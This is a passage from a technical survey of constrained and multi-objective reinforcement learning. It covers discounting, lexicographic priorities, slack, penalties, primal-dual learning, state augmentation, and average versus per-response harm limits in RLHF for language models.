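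Pitis proves that no choice of weights avoids this in general. He requires each individual ranking and the combined one to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, and the combined ranking to satisfy Pareto indifference. He also requires the method of combining to work for any individual rankings and to give every objective some influence. These conditions cannot all hold if the discount factors may differ.

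Suppose two plans are equally good for objective 1 but differ by $D$ for objective 2. By Harsanyi's theorem, their combined values differ by $w_2 D$. If the same action is added before both plans, dynamic consistency implies that the combined difference becomes $\gamma w_2 D$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor of the combined ranking. But objective 2 has discount factor $\gamma_2$, so its difference becomes $\gamma_2 D$, and the weighted sum gives $w_2 \gamma_2 D$. The two results agree only if $\gamma = \gamma_2$. The same argument with the objectives exchanged gives $\gamma = \gamma_1$, so the two objectives must have the same discount factor.

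One solution would be to impose a common discount factor on everyone, just as Harsanyi's theorem requires common probabilities. Pitis leaves open whether any common factor would be justified. For instance, there is no reason to assume that a married couple served by a household robot are equally patient.

His own solution is to let the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. After one day, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9, so play is worth 0.25 and work 0.27, and the agent works as planned. Each further day of work makes play less attractive relative to work. The state needs only one extra number per objective, far less than the full history. The combined reward is non-Markovian, meaning it depends on more than the current state and action, because the same day of play counts for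 less later.

Like the residual budget, the extra numbers in this solution preserve the preferences held on the first day, so an agent that follows them is precommitting. Pitis recognises the drawback that these initial preferences decide everything that follows, which economists call a first-period dictatorship. If the steps are generations, he sees no reason for later ones to carry out their ancestors' wishes.

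As a compromise, he proposes "historical discounting", which blends the inherited weights with fresh ones. If $y_i$ is the current weight of objective $i$ and $w_i$ its fresh weight, the new weight is

$$\eta\, y_i\, \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma} + (1-\eta)\, w_i,$$

where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. In his numerical example, the agent's tastes shift over ten steps from wanting to play now to enjoying play once every ten steps. With $\eta = 1$, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by the first day's standards. With $\eta = 0$, it ignores the past, plays for five days, and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 2.635. With $\eta = 0.9$, it plays once, works for 14 days, and then plays every tenth day. This is worth 3.105, so the first day loses only about 3 per cent of its best value and later tastes still have an effect.

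### Strict priorities

A lexicographic objective avoids exchange rates by ranking the objectives. It also escapes the theorem about discount factors. If work always has priority over play, the agent works every day, whatever the two discount factors are, and never changes its mind. Such a ranking gives up continuity, which Harsanyi's theorem needs. (It also gives up the day of play that made the best plan worth 3.20.)

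The mathematician Melvin Hausner characterised these rankings in 1954. In the version that Shakerinava and colleagues use, a ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence exactly when some utility $u$ assigns each lottery a list of $d$ numbers and the ranking follows the lexicographic order of these lists. A lottery's list is the probability-weighted average of the lists for its outcomes. With $d = 1$, this is ordinary expected utility.

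The utility is unique up to changes of the form $Au + b$, where $b$ is any list of $d$ numbers and $A$ is a lower triangular matrix (all entries above the diagonal are zero) with positive entries on the diagonal. Each number in the new list can therefore include multiples of higher-priority numbers but not of lower-priority ones. Adding a multiple of a higher-priority number doesn't change the ranking, because a lower-priority number matters only when the higher ones are tied.

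Shakerinava and colleagues extend the theorem to sequences of events by adding memorylessness. For an event $e$ followed by a sequence $\tau$, they obtain

$$u(e \cdot \tau) = r(e) + \Gamma(e)\, u(\tau),$$

where $r(e)$ is a list of $d$ rewards. The matrix $\Gamma(e)$ replaces the discount factor. It is either lower triangular with a positive diagonal or zero, in which case nothing after $e$ matters. This form follows directly from Hausner's uniqueness result. Unless $e$ ends everything, placing it before every sequence leaves the ranking unchanged, so $u(e \cdot \tau)$ is another valid utility for the same ranking. It must therefore equal $Au(\tau) + b$ for some $A$ and $b$, which become $\Gamma(e)$ and $r(e)$.

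The theorem needs one more assumption, because a finite list may not be enough when there are infinitely many possible sequences. For example, suppose the only event can repeat any number of times, and each run is infinitely better than every shorter one. This ranking satisfies all the axioms, but no finite $d$ can represent it.

For finite state and action sets, Shakerinava and colleagues prove that if every diagonal entry of $\Gamma(e)$ is below 1, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. An agent can therefore act optimally without randomising, remembering its past or changing its plan.

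The drawback is that no gain in a lower-priority objective can make up for any loss in a higher-priority one. If low cost has priority in the running example, the agent always drives carefully, whatever $u$ is. It would do so even if driving fast earned a million units of reward at a cost of 0.001. If reward has priority, it always drives fast, even if the cost is enormous. The lower objective matters only when options tie exactly on the higher one, and such ties may be rare when costs can vary continuously. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that objectives that cannot be traded off at all may be uncommon in practice.

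Ties are more likely when the top priority is to avoid a single disastrous outcome, because many policies may carry the same risk of it. Shakerinava and colleagues formalise this case with an axiom they call "Safety First", under which any lottery with a positive chance of the disaster is worse than every safe lottery. If preferences among safe lotteries are also continuous, the agent can rank all lotteries using two numbers. It first compares the probability of staying safe, then breaks ties by the expected utility if it stays safe.

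In their illustration, an agent has four steps, and some moves carry a 10 per cent risk of disaster. From one state, it gives up a high reward on the right because going left is safer. From another, both directions are equally risky, so it goes right for the reward. A similar example by Colaço Carr and colleagues treated all policies with the same minimal risk as equally good, but here the reward breaks the tie.

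The matrix for an event that neither ends the process nor causes the disaster is

$$\Gamma(e) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ r(e) & \gamma(e) \end{pmatrix},$$

where $r(e)$ now stands for the ordinary reward. The entry in the lower left corner reduces this reward in proportion to the probability of a later disaster. The first diagonal entry is 1, so the theorem on optimal policies, which requires entries below 1, does not cover this case directly. With a finite horizon, the result of Colaço Carr and colleagues fills the gap, since a lexicographic ranking satisfies full independence.

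In a single known environment, a large enough weight $w$ on the cost can often produce the same behavior as a priority. In the running example, any $w$ above 2.5 makes the agent drive carefully. But the required weight depends on the environment's rewards and costs, while the same priority applies in every environment.

### Priorities with slack

A natural way to soften a priority is to allow a small loss in the higher objective for the sake of the lower one. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, study this idea for agents that have to reach a goal at low expected cost. Each objective except the last has an allowance $\delta_i$, called slack. With $V_i(s_0)$ the expected cost of objective $i$ from the starting state and $V_i^*(s_0)$ its lowest value given the allowances for the objectives above it, the problem is

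$$\min_\pi V_k^\pi(s_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i^\pi(s_0) - V_i^*(s_0) \le \delta_i \;\text{ for all } i < k.$$

Each inequality is an expectation constraint judged from the start, so the agent is solving a series of CMDPs and the inconsistency returns.

Suppose cost has priority in the running example, with a slack of 1. The lowest expected cost from $x$ is $u/2$, and the agent may exceed it by at most 1, so $2q \le 1$ and the planned $q$ is $\tfrac12$. At $Y$, the lowest expected cost is zero, and a fresh slack of 1 gives $4q \le 1$, so $q = \tfrac14$. The plan can use a larger $q$ because half of all histories go to $U$, where the agent uses no slack.

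The value of $u$ no longer matters, which is an improvement on a fixed limit, because an unavoidable cost at $U$ raises the agent's expected cost and the lowest possible expected cost by the same amount. The choice at $Y$ now depends on the probability of reaching $Y$ and on whether the agent has a better use for the slack at $U$.

Measuring from the lowest possible cost also guarantees that some policy meets the requirement. Miura and colleagues prove that an optimal policy certain to reach the goal exists if at least one policy is certain to reach it and every policy that isn't has an infinite expected cost for the first objective. With $u = 7$, no policy meets a limit of 3, but the slack rule still gives $q = \tfrac12$. However, adding a lower-cost option tightens the requirement on all the others, even if the agent never uses it.

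The best policy may again have to randomise. In an example from Miura and colleagues, two routes lead to the goal. The first has a main cost of 0 and a secondary cost of 1, and the second has a main cost of 1 and a secondary cost of 0. With a slack of 0.3 on the main objective, the best policy takes the second route with probability 0.3, for an expected secondary cost of 0.7. A deterministic policy has to take the first route, with a secondary cost of 1.

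An older method gives each state its own slack and forbids actions in that state that lose more than the slack. This leaves an ordinary MDP with fewer actions at each stage, so its solution is consistent. In the running example, however, a slack of 1 at $Y$ rules out driving fast entirely, and the agent earns 5 instead of 7.5. Miura and colleagues report an earlier result that such policies can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy allowed by slack measured from the start.

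### Penalties on averages and on outcomes

Instead of forbidding costs above 3, a designer could charge $K$ for each unit above 3. It then matters a great deal whether the penalty applies to the expected cost or to the realised cost. The two objectives are

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - K \max\big(0,\, \mathbb{E}[C] - 3\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[R - K \max(0,\, C - 3)\big],$$

where $R$ and $C$ here stand for the total reward and cost of the history that actually occurs.

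The penalty on expected cost produces the same reversals as a CMDP. From $x$, raising $q$ by a small amount adds 5 times that amount to the expected reward and, once the average cost is above 3, adds $2K$ times that amount to the penalty. If $K$ is greater than 2.5, the agent therefore stops as soon as the average cost reaches 3, which gives $q = (6-u)/4$ for $u$ between 2 and 6. At $Y$, the same calculation gives $q = \tfrac34$. Softening the limit into a penalty removes the problem of infeasibility, but not the inconsistency. (If $K$ is below 2.5, the agent drives fast in both cases.)

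The penalty on realised cost is consistent. Driving fast from $Y$ costs 4 in total, which is 1 above the threshold, so it is worth $20 - K$. Driving carefully is worth 10. The agent drives fast if $K$ is below 10, regardless of $u$, because the penalty for a costly trip through $U$ is the same whatever the agent does at $Y$. This objective satisfies independence because it is an ordinary expected utility on whole histories.

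It does break memorylessness, because the penalty for driving fast depends on the cost the agent has already incurred. Suppose $K = 4$ and the agent reaches $Y$ after incurring a cost of $k$.

| Cost so far, $k$ | Extra penalty for driving fast | Extra reward | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | fast |
| 1 | 8 | 10 | fast |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | careful |
| 3 or more | 16 | 10 | careful |

The agent therefore needs $k$ as part of its state. Adding a running total to the state like this is sometimes called stock augmentation. With a finite horizon, the agent can then solve the problem backwards, as in Piunovskiy's method for path-wise limits, except that overspending has a finite penalty of $K\max(0,\, k-3)$ at the end. As $K$ grows, the agent behaves more like one with a path-wise limit of 3, but the problem still has a solution when $u$ is above 3. If the utility is also nonlinear in reward,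 the agent must track its reward so far as well.

Skalse and Abate show that this extra information is unavoidable in general. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two rewards on states and actions order all possible histories in the same way, then one total is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. So no such reward can represent a curved utility of the total, such as the ones economists use to describe risk aversion. Their intuition is that whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned. Roijers and colleagues also argue that the state generally needs this extra information, and warn that adding the history to it can make the problem too large to solve.

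An objective that depends only on expected totals does not need such a record when the start is fixed. Skalse and Abate suggest that it might, using an agent that maximises the smaller of two expected totals and can earn one unit of either at each step. This agent could keep track of the totals and even them out, but it could also make the expected totals equal without memory by tossing a fair coin at every step. For discounted totals, Szepesvári's result that a stationary policy can match the expected totals of any other policy implies that such an objective never needs memory.

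### What each kind of objective can express

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective by the policy rankings each can produce. In the paper, "outer" refers to a function of expected totals, and "inner" refers to the expectation of a function of realised totals.

Inner objectives cannot express a limit on an average. Suppose a designer wants a certain history to occur with probability at least 0.5 and does not care how far the probability exceeds that. To encourage this history, an inner objective has to assign it a higher value than others, so it also rewards increases in the probability beyond 0.5. An outer objective can jump from 0 to 1 when the probability reaches 0.5.

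Conversely, outer objectives with enough separate rewards can express everything that inner ones can. If the designer has one reward for each possible transition, the expected totals are the occupancy measure, which for a stationary policy determines the whole distribution of histories. Subramani and colleagues doubt that anyone could specify or optimise so many rewards in practice. They also find that allowing several rewards inside an inner objective adds no expressive power in principle, because a single reward can give every history a different total, from which an arbitrary function can recover the history. That function could be highly discontinuous, so the result has little practical value.

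Their analysis covers only stationary policies, and the first result depends on this. Suppose the agent makes the choice at $Y$ twice, and fast driving costs 4 each time. It can toss a fair coin before each choice, or toss once and do the same thing both times. Either way, it takes each action the same expected number of times, and its expected total cost is 4. But the expected excess over 3, counted as zero when the cost is below 3, is 1.75 with two tosses and 2.5 with one. The two policies therefore have the same value under any outer objective but can have different values under an inner penalty.

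This comparison of functions leaves out some lexicographic rankings. Subramani and colleagues point out that no function assigning a single real number to each policy can represent them.

Another possibility is to leave some options unranked. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi et al., 2026) studies how to learn from people who may call two histories incomparable, as when one is faster and the other safer. It builds on a decision-theory result that dropping completeness and keeping the other axioms leads to a utility with several components, in which one option is better only if no component favours the other. Independence holds, so chance events do not reverse the ranking. But at $Y$, driving fast has a higher reward and a higher cost than driving carefully, so the two are unranked, and the agent could plan one and do the other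 without violating the ranking.

The table below compares these approaches. In the running example, only the objectives that violate independence can make the best choice at $Y$ depend on the branch through $U$.

| Objective | What it can express | Axiom it gives up | Memory it needs for a consistent policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal discount factors | one exchange rate everywhere | none | none |
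| Weighted sum, different discount factors | an exchange rate that changes with time | memorylessness | one number per objective |
| Strict priorities | objectives that cannot be traded | continuity | none |
| Priorities with slack | small losses in the higher objective | independence and continuity | the slack assigned to each branch |
| Function of expected totals | limits and penalties on averages | independence; a hard limit also breaks continuity | the budget or plan fixed at the start |
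| Expectation of a function of realised totals | penalties on individual outcomes, risk aversion | memorylessness | the totals so far |
| Partial ranking | only improvements that cost nothing elsewhere | completeness | none, but it may not settle the choice |

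## What happens when constrained policies are learned?

The calculations so far assumed that the agent knows how likely each transition is. In reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't know this and has to improve its policy through trial and error. Many methods for constrained problems search for the policy and the Lagrange multiplier at the same time. These are called primal-dual methods because the policy is the primal variable and the multiplier is the dual one.

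### The learning loop

A primal-dual method starts with some policy and a price $\lambda \ge 0$, and repeats three steps.

1. Change the policy so that it earns more of the combined reward $r - \lambda c$.
2. Run the policy and measure its average cost $\hat{C}$.
3. Raise the price if the cost was over the limit, and lower it otherwise:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{C} - d)\big).$$

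The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the Lagrange multiplier changes. In some versions, known as dual descent, the agent finds the best policy for the current multiplier before the multiplier changes. In others, the agent takes only one small step towards that policy.

Suppose the agent in the running example uses dual descent with $u = 4$, $\eta = 0.4$ and an initial Lagrange multiplier of zero, and measures costs without error.

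| Round | Price | Best $q$ | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 7 | 2.4 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 2.4 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The pattern of rounds 8 and 9 then repeats forever. The two actions at $Y$ have equal value when the Lagrange multiplier is 2.5, so the policy switches from always taking one to always taking the other whenever the multiplier crosses that value. A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 2.5 but doesn't stop the switching.

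Over many rounds, the average cost approaches 3 and the average reward approaches 7.5, as in the optimal policy. The total excess over the limit is never more than 7 units, so after 1,000 rounds the average excess is at most 0.007. But no round uses the optimal policy. Half of the later rounds exceed the limit by 1, and the other half earn 2.5 units less reward than it would.

Smaller policy updates alone don't make learning converge. The gradient of the Lagrangian pushes $q$ up while the multiplier $\lambda$ is below 2.5, and $\lambda$ rises while $q$ is above $\tfrac12$. The pair $(q, \lambda)$ therefore circles the solution instead of approaching it. With simultaneous updates of step size $\eta$, the pair's distance from the solution grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 4\eta^2}$ per step, until $q$ reaches 0 or 1.

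### From an average of policies to a single policy

The usual guarantees for primal-dual methods apply to a mixture policy, which draws one of the policies from training at random and follows it. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this requires storing every policy, and that the policy drawn may badly violate the constraint.

Their second objection resembles Haviv's complaint about expectation constraints. The careful policies offset the fast ones only before the draw. If the draw produces a fast policy, the careful ones are branches that did not occur, and a company that installs the fast policy in all its taxis will use 4 units per trip on average.

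Averaging the policies into one gives $q = \tfrac12$ in the running example. This is much harder with neural networks, because averaging two networks' parameters does not average their behaviour.

Researchers have therefore looked for methods whose final policy is good. In a computational experiment from *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, a standard method was still oscillating at the end, and its last policy violated the constraint. Two modified methods satisfied the constraint. One added regularisation terms to the objective, which damped the oscillation but slightly reduced the reward.

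Lu and colleagues also use regularisation. They add a bonus for randomness, $\tau$ times the entropy of the policy, so that each price has exactly one best policy. At $Y$ this gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \exp\!\Big(\frac{10 - 4\lambda}{\tau}\Big).$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, $q$ is 0.98 when the Lagrange multiplier is 2.4, 0.5 at 2.5 and 0.02 at 2.6. The drop is steep but continuous, so the multiplier now has a value, 2.5, at which the agent chooses $q = \tfrac12$ and the multiplier stops changing.

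A second term, $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\lambda^2$, penalizes large values of $\lambda$ and helps $\lambda$ settle. It also makes the agent exceed the limit by $\mu\lambda$. With $\mu = 0.01$, the expected cost in the example would be about 3.025 instead of 3.

Lu and colleagues first compare methods on a problem with two actions. One earns a reward of 1, and the other adds 1 to a second quantity that must average at least 0.7. The best policy chooses them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. A standard primal-dual method kept oscillating over 1,000 steps, while the regularised method approached the optimum and met the requirement. The regularised method also settled without oscillation in two small grid problems with 21 and 25 states. For the grid problems, the researchers tuned each method and reported the setting that came closest to the optimum while ending within 0.001 of the limit.

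Their theorem applies when the policy is updated once for each update of the Lagrange multiplier and the initial policy is chosen carefully. The number of policy updates needed to get within $\epsilon$ of the optimum grows roughly as $\epsilon^{-3.5}$, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates.

A stable final policy is still the precommitment plan, since the method optimises from the original starting distribution.

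### The multiplier as part of the state

Another approach keeps the switching and makes it part of the agent's behaviour. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) train a policy that takes as inputs the state and the weight on each requirement (its Lagrange multiplier), so it can act under any weights. Each weight keeps changing after training, rising when the agent falls behind on that requirement and falling when it is ahead.

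They illustrate the need for this with a monitoring problem. An agent moves between a base and two regions, and must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much as possible at the base. From a region it can stay or return to the base, and from the base it must go to a region. The best policy always chooses between the two available moves with equal probability.

Each region has its own price. If both prices are below 1, the best response spends half the time at the base. If one region's price is above 1 and higher than the other's, the best response stays in that region forever. If both prices are 1, every policy is equally good, as in the running example when the price is 2.5.

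In the experiment, the agent's policy in one region switched between always leaving and always staying, but the agent still spent an average of one third of its time there, as required. A primal-dual method that took gradient steps switched in the same way, but more slowly. In a run of 400,000 short episodes, its policy changed about 8,000 episodes after the Lagrange multiplier had passed 1, because the agent had to relearn what to do. The multiplier kept rising during that delay, which made the temporary violations larger.

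In a larger test, the agent had to spend 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions of a square area. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met these requirements. The agent had no other reward to maximise, so the test covered only feasibility.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the long-run averages meet the requirements with probability one. The average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $B$ is a bound on how far any one step can be from a requirement. The guarantee holds only if the Lagrange multipliers keep being updated, and it doesn't apply to the policy at any one moment.

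They describe the price as a memory of past shortfalls. If the taxi repeats its trip daily, each jam at $U$ raises the price and makes careful driving more likely on later days. The choice at $Y$ then depends on $u$ through the energy the taxi has actually used. On a single trip, there are no past shortfalls, so with a starting price of zero and $u = 4$, the agent drives fast at $Y$ and its expected cost from $x$ is 4.

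### The remaining budget as part of the state

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) instead adds the remaining budget to the state, as in Piunovskiy's method for path-wise limits. When the budget runs out, a large finite penalty replaces the normal reward, so the method only approximates a path-wise limit. It changes the environment rather than the learning algorithm, so it works with many existing algorithms.

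The table compares it with constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and a primal-dual method, which both limit the average cost. In Reacher, a robot arm has to avoid an unsafe area. In Point Goal, a robot has to reach a goal next to an unsafe area.

| Task and limit | Method | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, 10 | no constraint | 18.15 | 19.14 | 19.36 |
| Reacher, 10 | CPO | 9.95 | 11.69 | 13.18 |
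| Reacher, 10 | primal-dual | 6.44 | 12.44 | 14.85 |
| Reacher, 10 | Sauté | 4.51 | 8.78 | 9.12 |
| Point Goal, 20 | no constraint | 16.18 | 52.00 | 55.08 |
| Point Goal, 20 | CPO | 17.92 | 52.00 | 58.04 |
| Point Goal, 20 | primal-dual | 19.21 | 52.00 | 55.05 |
| Point Goal, 20 | Sauté | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In Point Goal, CPO and the primal-dual method both have a mean cost below 20, but at least one in ten of their runs has a cost of 52 or more. Sauté keeps the cost at zero in at least 99 per cent of runs. Its average task score is 2.77, compared with 2.96 for the primal-dual method, a small difference relative to the variation between runs.

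These figures come from data collected during training and should be interpreted with care. The agent without a constraint already averages 16.18 in Point Goal, so an average limit of 20 barely constrains the other methods. The limit matters more in Reacher, but the primal-dual method did not converge there. CPO in Reacher is probably the fairest comparison, with a mean just under the limit and a 90 per cent quantile above it.

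In a double-pendulum balancing task, Sootla and colleagues found that the average-limit methods learned to keep costs low from some starting positions and to prioritise the task from others. The pendulum's motion is deterministic, so the branches are the starting positions, as in Szepesvári's two-state example.

Removing the budget from the state made the double-pendulum policy too cautious, so it left part of the budget unused and performed worse at the task. The same change did little harm in a simpler task, because all runs started from nearly the same position and had about the same budget left at each step.

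The agent can also train with many different budgets. Sootla and colleagues drew the initial budget at random between 5 and 100 and tested the policy on budgets of 40 and 80. The policy kept to these limits more reliably than one trained only on a budget of 60. In effect, the agent learns approximately the best action for each combination of state and remaining budget. A follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), proposes changing the initial budget on a schedule to reduce violations during training.

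More recent work uses a similar record for limits on averages. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, add a running balance $z$ to the state, which rises with each violation and falls when the agent does better than required. Each step then earns

$$r + \Phi(z) - \Phi(z'),$$

where $z'$ is the balance after the step. The function $\Phi$ is zero for negative balances, curves upwards at first, and then rises in a straight line. Its slope is therefore a price that starts at zero and grows with past violations up to a maximum. When one adds up the steps, the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves the total reward minus $\Phi$ of the final balance.

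This resembles the Lagrange multiplier in Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method, but here the agent can plan for how its actions will change the multiplier. Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the total violation and the total reward lost while learning grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, so the averages per step shrink towards zero. Their theorem assumes that the agent can always travel between the states that matter in the long run, which rules out separate chains like those in Haviv's example.

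### Language models under an average harm limit

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model to people's choices between responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds a cost model that scores harmfulness. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes the method as maximising expected reward subject to a limit on expected cost, with the language model and the multiplier updated together.

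The expectation is taken over both prompts and responses. Each action in a response adds a piece of text, and nothing else changes the state, so the only randomness besides the model's own is in which prompt it receives. The prompts are the branches, and once a user has sent one, the others are unrealised.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the resulting problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model answers two prompts at costs of $-10$ and 5, where a cost above zero means the response is unsafe. The average cost is $-2.5$, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. If the prompts are equally likely, the residual budget for the second prompt is 10, so the cost of that answer could double without breaking the limit.

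The negative scores make this worse because a very safe response can offset a harmful one, even though a very safe answer to one user does nothing for another, as with the risk of injury to taxi passengers.

Peng and colleagues propose RePO, which counts any negative cost $C$ as zero and requires the average of $\max(0, C)$ to be zero. This amounts to a ban on unsafe responses. Training scores safe responses only on helpfulness, but also gives unsafe ones a penalty whose weight can rise to a cap and never fall.

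RePO was tested on two small models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B. The cost model scored responses to one set of test prompts, and GPT-4 judged responses to another.

| Model | Training | Mean cost | Within the limit | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | initial | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | $-12.50$ | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | $-13.85$ | 96.08% | 72.03% |
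| Llama3.2-3B | initial | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | $-6.92$ | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | $-12.43$ | 91.46% | 68.60% |

After Safe RLHF, Alpaca-7B has an average cost far below zero, but more than 9 per cent of its responses are unsafe. RePO reduces this to about 4 per cent, so it doesn't fully meet its own stricter limit. The cost model that produced these scores was also used in training, which may make all the trained models look safer than they are. GPT-4 judged the responses much more strictly, but it also rated RePO safer.

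The comparison does not isolate the effect of the per-response limit. On Alpaca-7B, RePO has a lower average cost than Safe RLHF and a higher average reward (1.01 above the initial model, compared with 0.71 below it), so by these two measures it is the better solution even when only the average cost is limited. Some of its advantage may therefore come from more successful training rather than from the different limit.

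In another experiment, Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer, as complementary slackness would predict, since a limit with room to spare has a Lagrange multiplier of zero. Training under the per-response limit reduced the number of unsafe responses.

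Other replacements for the average limit go less far. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model meets the limit on expected harm. This protects against errors in estimating the average, but safe answers can still offset harmful ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions RAD, a method that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its mean.

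Outside language models, *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that one multiplier cannot enforce a separate limit in every state, because it applies the same penalty everywhere. The paper instead uses multipliers that vary with the state. For a language model, the equivalent would be a separate multiplier for each prompt.

### Testing for a reversal

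None of these experiments tests whether the best choice reverses after a fixed history. The work on oscillation measures whether the final policy is nearly optimal and within the limit from the original start, and the monitoring experiments measure long-run shares of time. Sootla et al. and Peng et al. show that individual runs or responses can exceed a limit that holds on average. These results are relevant because a reversal requires the plan's expected cost to exceed the limit on some branch. However, a single run can also exceed the limit through bad luck on a branch whose expected cost is within it.

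A direct test would be to train one agent from $x$ and another from $Y$, with the same limit and no cost incurred so far, and compare their choices at $Y$. With $u = 4$, the first should learn $q = \tfrac12$ and the second $q = \tfrac34$. A third agent, trained from $Y$ with the residual budget of 2, should learn $q = \tfrac12$ again. For a language model, one could train on a mixture of prompts, train again on only one type with the same average limit, and compare the answers to that type.

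Such a test needs a learning method that settles on a single policy, and several runs from each starting point. A primal-dual method that oscillates might stop at $q = 0$ in one run and $q = 1$ in the next, even if both runs start at $x$. Two agents could then differ at $Y$ for reasons unrelated to the history.
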